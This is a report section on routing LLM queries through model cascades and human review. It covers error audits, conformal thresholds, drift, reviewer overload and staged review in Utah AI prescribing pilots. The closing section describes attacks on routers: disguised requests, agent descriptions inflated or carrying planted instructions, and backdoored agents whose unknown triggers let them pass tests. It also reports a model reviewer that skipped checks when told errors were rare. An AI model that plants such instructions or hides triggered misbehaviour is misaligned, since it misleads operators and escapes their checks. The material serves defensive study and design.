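Routers for office work also miss some difficult queries. In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built a router and cascade of four models for financial, legal and customer-service text. They attribute 42% of the system's quality failures to multi-step reasoning, which the router could not anticipate because it read the query without the accompanying documents. Another 27% came from simply worded queries that needed a subtle answer.

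### Auditing the cheap procedure

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 760 stay on the cheap procedure and about 30 of those, or 4%, end in an error. An operator who doesn't know this can have staff check a random sample. If the true error rate is p and they check n cases, the standard error of their estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Checking 38 cases, or one in twenty, gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 6%. The audit would find no errors 46% of the time at the lower rate and 10% of the time at the higher one. Checking 400 cases reduces the standard error to about 1 point, enough to distinguish the two rates. Precision depends much more on the number of cases checked than on the percentage, so a service with 76,000 cases on the cheap procedure would also need about 400 checks. A small service can combine several weeks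 of cases if it hasn't changed its models or router during that time.

Staff should also run the high-assurance procedure on the sampled cases where they can, to find out which errors better routing could have prevented. In the example, it could have prevented about 19 of the 30.

Guo and colleagues report an audit from an eight-week customer-service pilot with about 5,000 queries a day. Two experienced staff members examined 500 random responses and judged 2.6% unacceptable, compared with a baseline of 1.8%. The 2.6% figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance, but the true increase could also be more than twice as large. The company accepted the increase in return for a 58% cut in model costs.

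Before an operator stops reviewing a type of case altogether, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends about 3/q consecutive clean checks, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate were q, a run that long would have about a 5% chance of occurring. A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 clean checks, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Checking more cases near the escalation threshold finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose 152 of the 760 cases only just stayed on the cheap procedure and 12% of them are wrong, compared with 2% of the other 608. A random audit of 100 cases would find about four errors, while checking 40 borderline cases and 60 others would find about six.

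The operator then has to reweight the results, because borderline cases make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. Each borderline case checked represents 152 ÷ 40 = 3.8 cases, and each of the others represents 608 ÷ 60 = 10.1. If staff find five errors in the first group and one in the second, the estimated error rate for all 760 cases is (5 × 3.8 + 1 × 10.1) ÷ 760, or 3.8%, compared with 6% in the sample.

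In this example, the standard error of the overall rate falls only from 2.0 to 1.8 points. The main benefit is better evidence about whether to move the threshold. Cases far from the threshold still need some checks because a router can be confident and wrong. The pharmacy request would probably be one of those cases.

### Thresholds with a statistical bound

An operator can also use checked cases in advance, to limit how often a wrong cheap answer gets through. A common method is conformal risk control. In a simple version, the operator chooses a threshold, applies it to n new cases with known results, and counts the m cases in which the system would accept a wrong answer. The threshold passes if

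(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable share of such errors. The added ones stand for the next case, which the formula treats as an error in advance. With α at 5% and 500 cases, the threshold can let through at most 24 errors. With only 38 cases, even a perfect result gives 1/39, or 2.6%, so it could not support a limit of 2%.

If the threshold fails, the operator switches to a safer procedure. On average, the system will then accept a wrong answer in no more than a fraction α of future cases. This holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the next case with any past one would not change the probabilities. The limit applies to the average over all cases, so the error rate for one type of request can be much higher.

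Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, apply the test to each model in a cascade. They count errors as a share of all queries, not of the answers each model accepts. If a model accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the cascade's overall error rate. The models' contributions sum to the overall rate because the system accepts only one answer per query. An operator can therefore divide α among the models and see which one exceeds its share. A company that promises "under 2% errors" on this basis should state that the figure is a share of all queries.

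Sun and colleagues' main results use an error limit of 45%. This is very loose, since the smallest of their three models was wrong only 25% of the time when it answered every question on a general knowledge test. Using separate limits instead of a single limit for the whole cascade reduced accepted errors by 1.3 to 2 points, or four to six questions out of 300 on each test. They chose 45% for this comparison because both methods passed at that limit on all three tests. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a limit chosen after seeing which ones pass.

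Guo and colleagues aimed for a more useful 5%. They measured how often their cascade accepted an inadequate answer after setting its thresholds with different numbers of cases:

| Cases used to set each threshold | Inadequate answers accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2% | 3.4–14.4% |
| 250 | 5.8% | 3.4–9.6% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 2.5–6.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 2.7–5.5% |

Even with 1,000 cases, the interval extends above the target. The procedure as described also doesn't seem to provide the stated guarantee. It places the threshold so that about 95% of a model's correct answers fall below it and avoid escalation. This limits needless escalation but doesn't limit how many wrong answers also avoid escalation. The measured rates are therefore better evidence than the guarantee.

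*RACER* (2026) has an existing router select a set of models instead of one, and calibrates the set to keep the risk of error within a statistical bound.

### When new cases differ from old ones

A new type of request breaks the assumption behind these bounds. When Guo and colleagues tested their cascade on an unfamiliar subject area, the share of inadequate answers it accepted rose from 4.2% to 8.1%. In the pilot, they reset the thresholds every week and the rate was 4.8%. The system also escalated two problems in the pilot that their benchmark had missed, text with scanning errors and messages that referred to earlier parts of a conversation.

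Gradual change can have the same effect. In tests on agents' tool calls, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that violations under one fixed threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7% as the data shifted. When the signals used for the decision were very noisy, recalibrating during use produced roughly half as many violations as another fixed threshold.

A model update can break a threshold even if the requests stay the same. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five models on a series of tasks and kept the thresholds from before the training. Each threshold controlled how many possible answers the model listed, and was set so that the list would include the correct one 90% of the time. In the worst case, the share of lists containing the correct answer fell from 92% to 61% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy stayed within three points of the original,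 so an operator who checked only accuracy after the update would have seen little wrong.

Training can change a model's probabilities a great deal without changing its first choice, and a cascade uses those probabilities to decide what to escalate. Shihab and colleagues restored the lists to within about two points of the target by setting aside 200 cases for each task and recalculating that task's threshold after every update. A single threshold shared across tasks worked less well. On the most varied series of tasks, it left the lists 5.6 points short of the target, compared with 1.8 points for separate thresholds.

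*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends testing thresholds separately on ordinary cases and on cases that imitate a likely change, then using the stricter threshold. In its experiments, the threshold from the imitated change was rarely stricter, so the extra test may add little. The paper also recommends statistical tests for drift and recertification after each update. Operators should report how many cases the system still handles along with its violations, since a system that escalates everything has no violations.

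### Reviewers with limited time

Many systems escalate their hardest cases to people, who can handle only so many. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V here is the number of cases that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' available time. If a shop escalates 240 cases that need five minutes each, it needs 20 hours of review. Two people with eight hours each can give every case only four minutes, or review 192 cases properly. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who received less time per application searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones.

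The threshold for escalation should therefore depend on the length of the review queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026) derive the best rule for sending a model's queries to an expert who is always right. Their rule is the earlier one for a perfect reviewer, with the delay that each review causes for later cases added to the cost of escalating. If an error costs $20 and a review $5, a long queue that adds $4 of delay lowers the confidence threshold from 75% to 55%.

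The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is, and it can check an answer only when an expert reviews the case. If the first few reviews happen to find the model's answers correct, the system may stop sending similar cases and never correct an estimate that is too high. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate, at the low end of what the reviews so far support. With few reviews the estimate is low, so the system keeps sending cases to experts.

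Simulations of the method used two small Qwen models and measured confidence by how many of 20 answers agreed. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time with the larger model and 68% with the smaller one. A policy that treated agreement as a reliable sign of correctness had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best method tested. That policy did much better on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative. Unlike real reviewers, the simulated experts never made mistakes or hurried.

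*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Reviews took 3.5 times as long to finish, which the paper attributes to longer queues, not closer reading. The size of a typical change stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This pattern fits declining attention, but reviewers may also have learned which changes were safe. The reported figures don't show whether they approved more defects.

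Reviewers' confidence is a poor sign that they reviewed carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They ran generic checks that were not designed to expose such defects. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. An operator that compares systems only by accuracy would miss this extra review work.

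Model reviewers can also become careless. In a test reported in *Counting the Bandages*, a model reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained errors. It approved or rejected 29 of 40 drafts without looking anything up when told that the rate was 3%, but looked something up every time when told the true rate. The test used only one model, with the costs of checking written into its prompt, but it suggests that telling a reviewer how reliable the cheap procedure is can undermine the review.

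According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before a specific failure reveals the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates hold steady, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Its remedies include rotating reviewers between tasks, removing output targets, and not letting people approve work they benefit from. Operators can also plant cases with known errors to measure directly how many the reviewers catch.

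### Looser review in stages

Utah is testing an AI prescriber under human review that becomes lighter over time. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a Nolla Health service that can write a patient's first acne prescription, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the launch. It relaxes certain rules for the company but is explicitly not a state endorsement.

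These stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. With one prescription per patient, 100 reviews without an error are evidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 are evidence that it is below 0.6%. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be a 90% chance of finding no such error in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of finding none in the first 500. The short list of treatments therefore matters as much as the reviews, because it limits the harm from undetected errors.

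An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a phase in which Doctronic checks 10% of cases, then a phase of random sampling. It also reports that in April the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

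The companies in both pilots continue sampling, so they keep learning about errors even after they trust the system, but this can be slow. With a 10% sample, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would appear in the checks about once in every 10,000 renewals.

### Attempts to influence the router

People can also cause routing errors deliberately. A user can word a request to look easier or harder than it is, as tests of ODAR with disguised questions showed. An agent's owner can mislead routers that rely on self-reports by exaggerating the agent's abilities, or can put instructions to the router in the agent's description.

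The most direct defence is a router that doesn't read descriptions. Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, propose one that relies on measured performance. The operator first runs every agent on a set of trusted questions. Each agent gets +1 for a correct answer without unauthorised tool calls, and −1 otherwise. The router then fits a matrix W that predicts these results from a question's embedding z. For a new request, it calculates

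s = Wz

which gives one score per agent, and picks the agent with the highest.

Manipulated descriptions succeeded at least 67% of the time against an ordinary router that read them. Their success rate against the new router was close to zero (0.2% to 2.4% on general knowledge questions), as expected, because the new router does not receive the descriptions. *Counting the Bandages* cites a similar finding from code review by language models, where removing misleading information restored error detection but a warning about it did not.

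Specially crafted requests are harder to block, because every router has to read the request in some form. Alsheich and colleagues reduced the success rate of these attacks by 20% compared with another router based on embeddings. Their method assumes that nobody has tampered with the test questions. It can detect an agent that misbehaves only when it sees certain words, but the test questions in their experiments included those words. An agent with an unknown trigger could pass the tests and receive real work, so agents still need restricted tools and a check before any consequential action.
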